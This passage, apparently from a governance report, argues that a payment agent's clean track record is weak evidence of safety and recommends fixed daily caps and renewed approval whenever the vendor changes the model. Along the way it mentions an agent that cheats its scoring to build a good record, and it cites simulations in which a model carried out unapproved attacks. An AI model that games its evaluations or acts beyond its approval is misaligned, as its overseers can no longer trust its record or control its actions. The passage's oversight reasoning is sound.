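Even 75,000 clean payments may be a poor guide to future risk. The payments were small, and a fraudster may wait until the limit goes up. An agent that cheats its scoring would also build up an excellent record. The vendor may also replace the model, and a good record with one version is weak evidence about the next. In simulations with some safeguards switched off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unapproved attacks more often than two of the company's earlier models, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs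 unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

An agent's track record is a sound basis for giving it more authority when its errors are frequent, small and easy to see, as in sorting claims or drafting letters. The unit can decide how quickly to do this because it sees the results every day. For large payments, the center should cap the agent's daily total based on how much the group could afford to lose before someone stops the agent. If the cap is $20,000, it should stay there even after a year without errors, and the unit should have to ask for approval again when the vendor changes the model.
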